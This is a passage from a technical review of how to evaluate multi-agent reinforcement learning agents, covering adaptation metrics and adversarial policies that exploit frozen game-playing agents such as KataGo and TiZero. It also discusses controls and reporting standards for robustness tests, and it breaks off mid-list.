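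Measuring regret before and after exposure compares this curve with the best attainable score. With a frozen co-player, that best score stays the same, so regret falls by exactly as much as the score rises. Regret also shows how much room the policy had to improve. A flat curve at 95% of the best attainable score means there was little left to learn, while a flat curve at 30% suggests that the policy is missing something.

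Recovery time is the number of steps or matches a policy needs, after its co-player switches tactics, to reach its usual score with the new tactics. A policy that never adapts recovers at once, because its behavior never depended on the old tactics. Recovery time therefore means little without the size of the initial drop in score.

The last measure is the loss when the experimenter erases the policy's memory:

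V(π, p) − V(π with its memory erased, p).

Both terms use the same parameters and the same co-player p, so the difference comes from the memory. But a footballer with a limited view also needs memory to keep track of the ball, and an empty memory may be an input the network rarely received in training. Erasing the memory only between matches lets the footballer keep track of the ball during play, and replacing it with a memory of matches with a different co-player avoids the unfamiliar empty input.

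Replacing the policy's memory with one from a different co-player is the clearest way to distinguish online adaptation from a good all-purpose policy. If the score drops, the policy was using information about its current co-player. A score that rises during play with a frozen co-player is almost as informative and easier to obtain, although the policy might be learning about the environment rather than the co-player. Even a policy that never changes can show low regret after exposure or a short recovery time.

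### L2E: opponents that stay hard to exploit

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, trained agents to benefit quickly from further training. The agent starts with parameters θ, plays a few games against an opponent y and takes a gradient step, which is a small change to its parameters in the direction that should raise its reward:

θ_y = θ − α ∇L_y(θ).

Here L_y is the negative of the expected reward against y, and α is the step size. θ is then trained to minimise the sum of L_y(θ_y) over many opponents. Only the loss after adjustment counts, so the starting policy may play badly as long as it improves fast.

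L2E generates its training opponents on the same principle. An ordinary adversary exploits flaws in the current policy, but the policy might fix many of them after a few games of learning. L2E trains an opponent to minimise the reward the policy earns after adjusting, so the opponent has to find flaws that remain. A second procedure adds opponents that play differently from those already in the pool.

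Wu and colleagues tested the agents in two-player Leduc poker, allowing each method three gradient steps against each opponent. They trained MAML, an earlier method for fast adjustment, against random or hand-specified opponents. The other comparison method uses the games to build an explicit model of the opponent, then learns a response to that model. The figures are average returns after adjustment.

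| Opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays by the strength of its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Plays almost optimally | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Cheats by seeing all the cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

The comparison with MAML keeps the amount of adjustment the same and mainly varies the training opponents. Training with L2E's opponents gave much better results in four of the five cases. No player can expect to win much against near-optimal play, so L2E had almost no regret in that case. Its heavier loss to the cheating opponent may have been partly unavoidable.

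However, a score measured after adjustment depends on both how good the starting policy was and how much it improved. Wu and colleagues also report that L2E's returns rose quickly over the gradient steps, so adjustment accounts for part of its performance. To tell how much of L2E's lead over its rivals came from its starting policy and how much from improvement, we would also need the rivals' scores before adjustment.

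In a small rock-paper-scissors experiment, L2E's starting policy settled near equal probabilities for the three moves, and three gradient steps against an opponent who always played rock turned it towards paper. A second network, trained to imitate equal probabilities, changed much more slowly. The two networks played almost alike before adjustment, so a test of their frozen play would not have shown the difference. All of L2E's tests are two-player contests, so they don't show whether a team could adjust its members together this quickly.

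### TALENTS: following a partner who changes

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, a system that adjusts during a match without changing its parameters. Its designers recorded games between many different Overcooked agents and trained a network to compress each agent's recent play into a few numbers that it could use to predict the agent's next actions. They grouped these summaries into clusters, each representing one style of play. They then trained a cook agent with partners generated from each cluster, telling it which cluster its partner came from.

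With a new partner, the cook has to infer the cluster. Each of the K clusters has a weight w_c, and all the weights start equal. At every step, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. Its loss ℓ_c is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the partner actually did. The update multiplies w_c by exp(−η ℓ_c), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then shares a small fraction α of the total equally among the clusters:

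w_c ← (1 − α) w_c + α/K.

The cook plays its response to whichever cluster has the most weight.

The sharing step matters when a partner changes style. Suppose there are two clusters, and each action the partner takes doubles the odds in favour of the right one. After 100 actions without sharing, the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the partner then switches to the other style, the cook needs another 100 actions to bring the odds back to even. With sharing and α at 1%, the less likely cluster always keeps at least half a percent of the weight, so about seven actions put it ahead after a switch.

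The designers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through an episode with one who had different preferences. A version of TALENTS that lacked only the sharing step earned less than the full system in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, attributes this to a bias towards the original partner that had become too strong to reverse. Because both versions used the same trained cook and clusters, this is good evidence that tracking the partner improved the score. But comparing the halves doesn't show how long recovery took, or how either version would compare with a cook that made no inference at all.

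The sharing method, called fixed share, also has a mathematical guarantee. Over T steps, its total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of m clusters by at most an amount of order

√(T (m ln K + m ln(T/m))).

If m stays fixed while T grows, the excess per step shrinks towards zero, which is why researchers call such methods "no-regret". The losses in the algorithm are errors in predicting the partner's actions, not unserved soups, and a cook can predict its partner well and still respond badly. The bound therefore doesn't support the claim in *Adaptively Coordinating* that, with a truly novel partner, the cook will do no worse than the best response to the closest familiar style.

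Average scores with 12 held-out partners are weaker evidence of adaptation. TALENTS had the highest average in three of four kitchens, but its training also differed from that of its rivals. In the ring-shaped kitchen, one of those three, TALENTS scored 648 and a simpler agent trained on a population of partners with varied preferences scored 640. In the kitchen with the strictest division of labour, the simpler agent outscored TALENTS whichever population the researchers used for training. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either rival, but the scores were totals for four-minute rounds, so they do not show how much of the lead came from adjustment during play.

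### CooT: learning from the last five episodes

CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, adjusts between episodes. It uses the same kind of network as a language model and takes its recent history with the partner as input. Wang and colleagues trained it on games in which 36 agents with unusual preferences each played with a best-response partner trained for them. CooT learned to predict what the best-response partner would do in a new situation, given several past episodes. At test time its parameters stay fixed. Its memory starts empty and holds up to the last five episodes.

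Over 50 episodes with each unseen partner, CooT's average score rose during the first 15 or so and then held steady, while the scores of competing methods stayed mostly flat. CooT's first episode differs from later ones only in that its memory is empty, so the gap between early and late scores also estimates how much erasing its memory between episodes would lower its score. The memory is full after five episodes, so later gains must come from the content of the remembered episodes rather than their number.

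Averaged over five kitchens, CooT reached 57% of the best-response score, and the best rivals reached 44%. Wang and colleagues also trained a memoryless imitator on the same recordings, which helps to show where memory is useful. In a kitchen where the cooks work in separate zones, the imitator reached 94% of the best-response score and CooT 96%. In a kitchen with several recipes, the imitator reached 10% and CooT 50%. A benchmark made up of kitchens like the one with separate zones would show almost no benefit from online adaptation, however good the method. In two of the five kitchens, an agent trained with a varied population scored slightly higher than CooT, but by less than the variation between training runs.

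To test recovery, the group let CooT play with one partner, then swapped in another without clearing the memory. Of the three partners used, one disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided picking up dishes. CooT took one to six episodes, 3.7 on average, to reach its normal score with the new partner. After five episodes the memory contains nothing from the old partner, so the slowest recoveries took at least as long as replacing the old memory. The recoveries in one or two episodes are more interesting because most of the memory still came from the old partner. CooT may have given more weight to recent evidence, or the two partners may have needed much the same response. The size of the drop right after the swap would help decide between these explanations.

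CooT's average score was 33.9 with a memory of one episode, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think older episodes become misleading as CooT changes its own play. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the scores of separately trained copies of CooT in the same kitchen had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

People noticed some of this. In a study, 36 participants played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, and half chose CooT as their favourite. Nine mentioned in their comments that it adapted, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But on average they rated CooT 3.1 for adaptivity and an agent that kept no memory between rounds 2.9, so such ratings are a coarse measure of adaptivity.

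### NestRL: partners who adapt as well

The agents in the TALENTS and CooT tests mostly faced partners whose preferences stayed the same until an experimenter swapped them. People adjust to their partners too, and two agents that both try to adjust can interfere with each other.

Biswas and colleagues studied this in an Overcooked kitchen with three recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook's side. They trained agents in levels. Level 0 agents are scripted cooks, each committed to one recipe. Level 1 agents train with these cooks and typically learn to wait, see which recipe the other cook has started, and join in. The NestRL agent, at level 2, trains with level 1 agents. Their parameters are frozen, but their behaviour still changes because the recipe they make depends on what their partner does.

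Freezing each level prevents the private conventions that arise when two agents learn together. Agents that trained simultaneously succeeded every time with their own training partners but only 19% of the time with partners from other runs.

Five existing methods for adapting to partners succeeded about 95% of the time with the scripted cooks. Biswas and colleagues then paired the methods with ten new level 1 partners, in rounds of five episodes. They also retrained each method with level 1 partners instead of scripted ones, which they call nested training. The last row shows NestRL's own network.

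| Method | Trained with scripted cooks | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| NestRL's network | 63% | 82% |

The network and the test partners are the same within each row, so the gain comes from the change of training partners. Comparing rows is harder because each method faced level 1 partners built with its own network.

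Agents trained with the five methods can adapt. The scripted cooks make three different recipes, and an agent that always made the same one would succeed with only one cook in three, so the agents had to respond to what their partner was making to reach 95%. But they learned to follow, which fails when the partner is also waiting for the other to choose a recipe. In the new pairings they committed to a recipe first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, whereas the NestRL agent did so in 80%.

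The drop could also be due to the partners being unfamiliar rather than adaptive, because the methods had trained with the scripted cooks but not with the level 1 agents. A separate test in a foraging game helps a little to distinguish the two causes. In that test, learning to cope with adaptive partners carried over to scripted ones, but not the reverse. The NestRL agent, which had trained only with adaptive partners, succeeded 94% of the time with scripted partners and 86% with new adaptive ones. The older methods succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with scripted partners and 38% to 58% with new adaptive ones.

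Comparing LIAM with LIAMX comes close to testing the effect of memory. They are the same network, except that LIAM clears its memory after each episode and LIAMX keeps it for the whole round. LIAMX scored lower than LIAM with scripted training partners (35% against 50%) and higher with adaptive ones (92% against 70%). Erasing the memory of a single trained agent would isolate the effect of memory better, because LIAM and LIAMX trained separately and met different partners.

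High success with adaptive partners does not show that an agent adapts during play. Every level 1 partner in this kitchen can make every recipe, and when the NestRL agent leads, its partner's first ingredient belongs to the same recipe 84% of the time. An agent that always made the same salad might therefore do well here, because its partner would do all the adapting.

Biswas and colleagues made this strategy much less useful in a second kitchen, where each partner can make only two of six recipes. The NestRL agent succeeded 77% of the time, while the older methods, which were trained with scripted cooks, succeeded 28% to 41% of the time. The NestRL agent often picks up one ingredient and holds it while it watches the partner. The partner typically reacts after 12 steps if it can use the ingredient and after 29 if it can't. When the agent's first choice was wrong, it switched in 61% of cases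 to something the partner could make, but only 21% of those episodes ended in success. The older methods did not get nested training in this kitchen, so the gap in success rates may reflect the training partners more than the design of the agent.

Results from the same two kitchens show how an average can hide change during play. The group also tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, without training it for the task. In the first kitchen it succeeded 89% of the time, with no clear change between the first episode of a round (87%) and the fifth (92%). In the second it averaged only 33%, but its success rate rose from 16% to 46% over the five episodes. That is a much stronger sign of adjustment than in the first kitchen, though some of the rise may be due to the partners, which also remembered earlier episodes.

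The same doubt applies to the study with people. Twenty-five participants played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE. They delivered the dish in 80% of episodes with NestRL and 52% with PACE, and success rose over the episodes of a round only with NestRL. Since the same people played with both agents, general practice at the game cannot easily explain the difference, but they may have found the NestRL agent's habits easier to learn. An experimenter could test this by clearing the agent's memory halfway through some rounds, without telling the participants, and checking whether the gains disappear. Replaying the recorded human moves would not be an adequate test, because a recording cannot respond to the agent.

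Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated games. A result with adaptive partners therefore can't be assumed to hold beyond the kind of adaptation those partners use, which in NestRL's case is mostly waiting and following.

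## Does losing to a trained opponent show poor adaptability?

A frozen team might lose badly to an opponent trained against it for at least three reasons. The team may cope poorly with anything unfamiliar. It may be sound in general but have a narrow flaw, which the adversary found because its reward depended on finding one. Or the adversary may be the better player, and would have beaten most other teams too. People who call a team unadaptable usually mean the first, but the defeat alone doesn't show which reason applies.

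Researchers disagree about which explanation is right. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most of the policies they defeated cope well with strange opponents unless the strange behaviour has been optimised against them. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, blamed a football team's errors on overfitting, meaning that the players had adjusted too closely to the situations and opponents they met in training. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, tests generalisation and exploitability separately, the first with line-ups of Pokémon that the agent did not train with and the second with a trained adversary.

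### The blocker that never stands up

The best-known experiment on this question, from Gleave and colleagues' study, is a race between a runner and a blocker, both simulated humanoid robots. Like all the victims in the study, the runner had learned by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each race, positive for a win and negative otherwise. They trained five such blockers from different random seeds and tested the best one in 1,000 races.

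The adversary won 86% of its games against the runner, while the normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary is not a better blocker in any ordinary sense. The normal blocker won far fewer races despite having at least 34 times as much training, and a robot lying on the floor should be easy to run past.

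### Hiding the blocker from the runner

To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner. They replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed value from a typical starting position, without otherwise changing the network. The table gives the blocker's share of wins.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
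| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, as expected, because it could not see what it had to dodge. But it won 99% of its races against the adversary. The same network with the same parameters had nearly always lost to the adversary when it could see its opponent, so masking alone caused the improvement.

So the adversary won by influencing what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The result also shows that the race was easy to win, since the masked runner won 99% of its races against the adversary. The ordinary runner won about 14%, so its regret was at least 85 percentage points.

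### Whether any strange opponent would do

The adversary's particular positions must have mattered, because the runner could cope with some other very odd opponents. Gleave and colleagues tested two crude ones, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of its games in the race and in sumo wrestling. This weakens one defence of the general-weakness explanation, that the runner had never seen a robot lying on the floor and any strange sight might have made it fall.

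The evidence for a narrow flaw is much weaker in the penalty shoot-out than in the race. The two crude opponents won between 30% and 50% of the penalty games. A motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so these kickers may have had a broader problem than the runner did.

The group also recorded the activations in the victims' networks, which are the numbers a network computes while choosing an action, during games against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. Activations from games against the adversary were the least probable.

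This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the network into states that training never covered, but that can't be the whole explanation. Activations from games against the random opponent were almost as improbable, and the random opponent hardly ever won a race. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as improbable as those produced by the random opponent. Unusual activations show that a network is in a situation unlike its training, but they don't show that it will fail. The masking test is better evidence because it changes the suspected cause and measures how the result changes.

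The sumo results also suggest that the flaws were narrow. A wrestler that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, which had learned by the same method, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. If self-play had left all three victims unable to deal with unusual wrestlers, the results should have been more similar.

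The adversaries did much worse in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers describing the adversary's joints, compared with 24 for humanoids, which gives the adversary fewer combinations to search for a harmful one. This is plausible, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

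These one-against-one contests leave out much of what can go wrong in a team, whose members also have to pass, divide up tasks and cover for one another.

### Searching for bad positions in eleven-a-side football

TiZero is a team for the eleven-a-side mode of Google Research Football. Ten learned agents control the outfield players, and the game's built-in AI controls the goalkeeper. The team trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier methods by a wide margin.

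Samvelyan and colleagues tested the frozen team with MADRID, which searches for starting positions from which the team plays badly and does not train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also covers these experiments.

A starting position consists of the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and stores the worst position found so far in each cell. It then repeats three steps:

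1. Pick a stored position and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Play several short games from the new position, each lasting at most 128 steps. (A full match has 3,000.)
3. Store the new position if its cell is empty or if TiZero does worse from it than from the position already there.

The search keeps the worst case for each cell, so it produces failures from all over the pitch instead of many versions of one failure. The general technique is called MAP-Elites.

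"Worse" here means higher regret. For a starting position θ and a reference policy r, MADRID estimates

R(θ, r) = V_θ(r, TiZero) − V_θ(TiZero, TiZero),

where V_θ(x, y) is the average result for team x when it plays y from θ, counting 1 if x scores, −1 if y scores and 0 if nobody does. Both terms use the same position and the same opponent, so hopeless positions produce no regret. The reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three scripted teams, and MADRID kept a separate map of the pitch for each. The true regret may be higher than the estimate because none of these policies is optimal.

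From random starting positions, TiZero's average regret was slightly below zero, meaning it did a little better than the reference policies. After 5,000 rounds of search, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions, so superior opponents can't explain TiZero's shortfall there.

TiZero's players made some startling errors, such as shooting into their own goal from positions where a reference policy launched a counterattack. They passed to teammates who were plainly offside. They sprinted all the time, and in one example three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. In another, the whole team ran back towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponent's goal, leaving a single attacker without support.

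The regret estimates are probably too high. MADRID averages only four repetitions for each position and keeps the highest estimates, some of which will be high by chance. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score in half their games from some position and never concede. The true regret is zero, but with four games each, the estimate will be 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. Chance can't explain all of the regret, though, because a simpler search that also kept the highest estimates but drew every new position at random found less regret than MADRID did.

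Samvelyan and colleagues' explanation, overfitting, is only partly convincing. Twenty players scattered at random over a pitch is an unfamiliar situation, and TiZero handled such situations at least as well as the reference policies did, though all of these policies may handle them badly. But Samvelyan and colleagues describe 11 kinds of error, in attack and in defence, which is too many to call a narrow flaw. TiZero seems to have many specific weaknesses, each of which appears only in certain situations. MADRID doesn't measure how often these situations arise in real matches.

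### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a beginner's opponent

Even very strong policies can have flaws this bad, and the best example is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained their adversary with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players.

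The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. A person who has played for a few months might see the danger and save the stones.

The same adversary lost to a novice on the research team and ranked as a beginner over more than 2,300 games on a public server. A program can therefore have high general skill and still have a severe flaw. This flaw has also been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new ring attacks that beat later versions of KataGo, even after its developer had added ring positions to its training.

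Wang and colleagues point out that someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, which would reveal no particular flaw. They therefore look for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to a player the victim can beat. The football agents A and B formed the same non-transitive pattern with the built-in side.

An earlier adversary from the same project tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too soon. It won 99.9% of its games against the newest version of KataGo's network, but late in the adversary's training it was winning only about 22% against a version from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A better player would have beaten the weaker version more often than the newest one.

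### Four controls for interpreting a defeat

These experiments suggest four controls that a tester should run before explaining a defeat. The table gives the result to expect under each explanation.

| Control | General weakness | Narrow flaw | Stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally trained opponent aimed at a different team | Team loses | Team wins | Team loses |
| The adversary plays other teams | Adversary may lose | Adversary mostly loses | Adversary wins |
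| Random and motionless opponents | Team often loses | Team wins | Team wins |
| A fresh team trains against the frozen adversary | Fresh team wins | Fresh team wins | Fresh team struggles |

**An equally trained opponent.** A tester can train a second adversary by the same method and with the same budget, but against a different team. If the original team beats this adversary, which is as well trained as the first and just as new to the team, the original defeat must have depended on the first adversary's training against that particular team. This control is the most informative of the four because such a result counts against both general weakness in the team and a stronger opponent as explanations. If the team also loses to the second adversary, a narrow flaw becomes unlikely, unless the two teams share it.

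Losing to a trained adversary is so common that it is also worth training adversaries against several teams and comparing the results. The exploiter in *Reinforcement Learning* beat every policy, but its success rate varied between them. A policy trained without a learning opponent was easier to exploit than almost all those from two-player training.

An adversary that loses to teams the original team can beat isn't simply a stronger player. But its failure to beat another team doesn't show that the other team lacks the flaw. The ring-building adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. A Go expert in the group then learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other people have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero had the flaw too, but the adversary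 was bad at exploiting it because it chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do.

With two teams and two adversaries, a tester can combine these two controls in one number. Let L(i, j) be the percentage of games that team i loses to adversary j, where adversary 1 trained against team 1 and adversary 2 against team 2. Then

S = [L(1, 1) − L(1, 2)] − [L(2, 1) − L(2, 2)]

measures how much the adversaries gain from playing their own targets. Suppose adversary 1 is just a strong player that beats both teams 90% of the time, while adversary 2 beats both 50% of the time. S is then 40 − 40 = 0. Now suppose that team 1 loses 90% to its own adversary and 30% to the other, while team 2 loses 25% to adversary 1 and 85% to its own. S is then 60 + 60 = 120 points, and targeting explains most of the defeats. Win rates can't go above 100%, so S is only a rough guide when one adversary wins nearly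 everything.

**Random and motionless opponents** take little compute, and they can show whether a team has the crudest kind of general weakness, in which almost any odd behaviour beats it. The early version of KataGo that resisted the passing trick lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random when KataGo played without search. The newest version did much better. The most successful of four simple scripted attacks won 45% of its games as White when KataGo played without search, and none of the four worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move.

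A team that beats random opponents may still lose to competent ones with unfamiliar tactics. Only skilled held-out opponents can test for this weakness, and the second adversary can serve as one.

The tester can freeze the adversary and train a fresh team against it. If the fresh team wins, the original team's defeat was avoidable, which rules out an unbeatable opponent or a hopelessly one-sided game as the explanation. A win doesn't show whether the original team has a narrow flaw or a general weakness. A loss is also hard to interpret, because the fresh team may just have failed to learn, as every algorithm did with two marines against one zealot.

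A problem with this standard is that the fresh team knows what the adversary will do, while a team meeting it for the first time does not and may be unable to find out in time. The masked runner and the Go novice are better evidence because neither had trained against the adversary, yet both beat it easily. A generally competent player should therefore have beaten it too.

### When the adversary is a teammate

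A fresh team is most important as a control when the adversary is a hostile teammate, because such a teammate may be able to keep any team's score at zero. The specialist teams that Kazari and Dán trained for each attack in StarCraft were such a control.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) builds the control into the attack by requiring the adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner. An adversary that ruins the task for everyone fails this condition, because it could always do better by cooperating. In practice, the adversary trains only to score well with a helper agent, called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that lead the adversary to habits that clash with the victim's.

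One of their victims was an Overcooked agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary they found. The victim relied on both cooks walking around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Going anticlockwise is sensible with a partner that does the same, so this defeat shows a real dependence on one convention.

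Lauffer and colleagues also compared attacks in a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. Every victim scored zero against an unrestricted attack, including one that had scored 0.98 in training and one that had scored nothing. The researchers then added a control by using an attack that searches for partners with whom another agent does well but the victim does not. Against this attack, the agent trained by self-play scored 0.16 and an agent trained with one of the researchers' own methods scored 0.84, although the two had almost the same score in training.

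### One bad player or a bad team

Even when the controls suggest a flaw in the team, a low score doesn't show whether the members failed to work together or one of them played badly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by a single agent's inability to act well. They acknowledge that their measure of failure, a total reward in the lowest 5% for that team, can't distinguish between the two.

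The researchers checked how often low scores coincided with visible clashes in a task where two agents have to spread out over two landmarks. When each agent had its own network, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Collisions were about twice as common in failures, but more than half of the failures had none.

Gross and colleagues propose a more direct sign, a large disagreement between teammates' estimates of future reward. Teammates who share a reward should expect roughly the same total from any given situation, so a large disagreement suggests that they are working at cross purposes. When agents had separate networks, a large disagreement occurred at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of other episodes. When both agents used one shared network, the rate was about 25% in failed and other episodes alike. The method also requires each agent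 to estimate future reward individually, which agents in many teams do not do.

A tester with a simulator could instead replay the moments before a failure and change one member's actions at a time. If only one member could have prevented the failure, as with TiZero's own goals, that member played badly. If either of two members could have prevented it, the problem is more likely to be coordination. For example, when two guards go to the same door, either could have gone to the other door.

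### Losing without a chance to adapt

None of this shows whether a team is bad at online adaptation. The runner in Gleave and colleagues' race had no memory, so it could not have noticed during a race that its opponent never got up. Further training did teach it to beat that particular adversary, but only by changing its parameters. The kickers in the shoot-out had a memory, but the adversaries still beat most of them more often than normal goalkeepers did.

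KataGo lost to the same strategy in hundreds of games, which no human professional would do. But its parameters were frozen during the test and it kept no memory between games, so it could not learn from its defeats. TiZero's players have a memory, but MADRID's games are so short that they have little time to use it. To test whether a team learns to resist an adversary, the team would have to play a series of matches against it and keep its memory throughout.

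## What does surviving a trained opponent show?

A frozen team may lose little in the test either because it is hard to beat or because the adversary was too weak, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in image recognition, where researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against images altered to fool a network, and stronger attacks later broke most of them.

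Failing to find a strong adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the strongest of several adversaries beats a football team by an average of 0.1 goals a match, the team's exploitability is at least 0.1 goals but could be five. An upper bound requires an exact calculation or a proof.

### How often a search misses a flaw

Suppose a team has a serious flaw and each training run finds it with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that k of them all miss it is

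(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent training run has a 20% chance of finding an existing flaw, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. An experimenter who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a flaw existed should still put the chance at about 25% after five runs don't find it.

Even this is optimistic, because runs that differ only in their random seed have the same blind spots. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of finding each flaw in one half of all flaws, and no chance of finding the others. The average chance is still 20%, but five runs now miss a randomly chosen flaw 54% of the time, and no number of runs can bring that below 50%. Using different methods helps more than adding runs. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trained one adversary with PPO, one with the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, and a third that looks one step ahead and takes the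 action with the highest estimated value.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) measured how repeating an attack affects agents' success rates. The attacks alter what agents observe while they find routes past one another. Each attack starts from a random alteration and improves it step by step. Success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points lower when taken from the worst of five starts instead of a single start. The best-defended policy stayed well ahead of the undefended one, but a drop of that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched teams.

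The number of test games is a separate source of uncertainty. A team that loses none of 32 games to an adversary could still have a true loss rate of about 9%, since a team with that rate has about a 5% chance of losing none. For more than about 30 games without a loss, a common approximation for the highest loss rate that leaves this 5% chance is 3/n, where n is the number of games. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this approximation for trials in which no patient suffered a side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In a frozen-team test, playing 3,000 games instead of 32 gives a much better estimate of the loss rate against one adversary, but it doesn't make up for a search that missed the team's flaw.

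### Planting a flaw to test the search

Zimmermann and colleagues propose testing an attack by running it on a network with a known flaw. To make one, they retrain only the last layer of the original network, so that some small alteration of each test image is certain to fool it. If the attack can't find this planted flaw, its failure to find one in the original network is weak evidence that none exists. They also try random alterations, to see how hard the planted flaw is to find. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed this check. Other researchers had already broken the defences in nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two.

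The same idea could work for a frozen team. An experimenter could add a rule to a football team that makes its defenders stand still whenever an opponent takes the ball into one particular corner, and then train adversaries in the usual way. If four of 20 adversaries find the flaw, the estimate of p is 0.2. The 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44, so the number of runs needed to bring the chance of a miss below 5% could be from 6 to 51. The team's real flaws may also be harder to find than the planted one.

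An easier check comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for studies of image classifiers, which recommends making attacks more powerful until they always succeed. In football, the experimenter could make the adversary's players faster. If they still can't win at twice the normal speed, the adversary was probably trained poorly.

### Two searches with limited budgets

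Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, tested policies for Battleship and Goofspiel, a bidding card game, in versions too large for exact calculation. For each seat, they trained ten adversaries with PPO for 3,000 updates, tested each over 100,000 games and kept the highest score. They call the sum of the two seats' highest scores a "budgeted lower bound" and warn against comparing it with results from any other budget.

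With 100,000 games per adversary, picking the highest score adds almost no bias. However, the margins of error that Holeček and Lisý report come from training the tested policy ten times, so they don't measure how much the ten adversaries differed. That variation would be useful to know because if one adversary did far better than the other nine, an eleventh might do better still.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained adversaries against programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves without searching ahead. Rubin's program searches through possible turns, using sampled guesses about the cards it can't see. An adversary trained against ByteRL won 90% of its games, while adversaries trained in the same way against two versions of Rubin's program won 62% and 69%. The version that held its adversary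 to 62% was about even with ByteRL in direct play, although their adversaries' win rates differed by 28 percentage points.

This is good evidence that searching ahead made the program harder to exploit with this attack, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Rubin ran only one attack per program, so the seven-point difference between the two versions could be luck. Rubin's programs also had full information about the adversary's deck. In direct play against ByteRL, the win rate was 60% with that information, 57% with a good guess at the deck, and 51% with no information about it. The version that Rubin entered in timed matches under competition rules searched more deeply, and nobody has attacked it.

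### What a study should report

A report that an adversary failed is only useful if readers can judge how hard it tried. They need to know at least:

- the budget, in games or updates per adversary, preferably with a curve of the adversary's score, because a curve that is still rising means that training stopped too early;
- the number of seeds, counted separately for the adversaries and for the frozen teams;
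- the access, meaning what the adversary could see of the team and its policy, and what the team knew about the adversary;
- the adversary's reward, which may differ from the quantity that the study reports;
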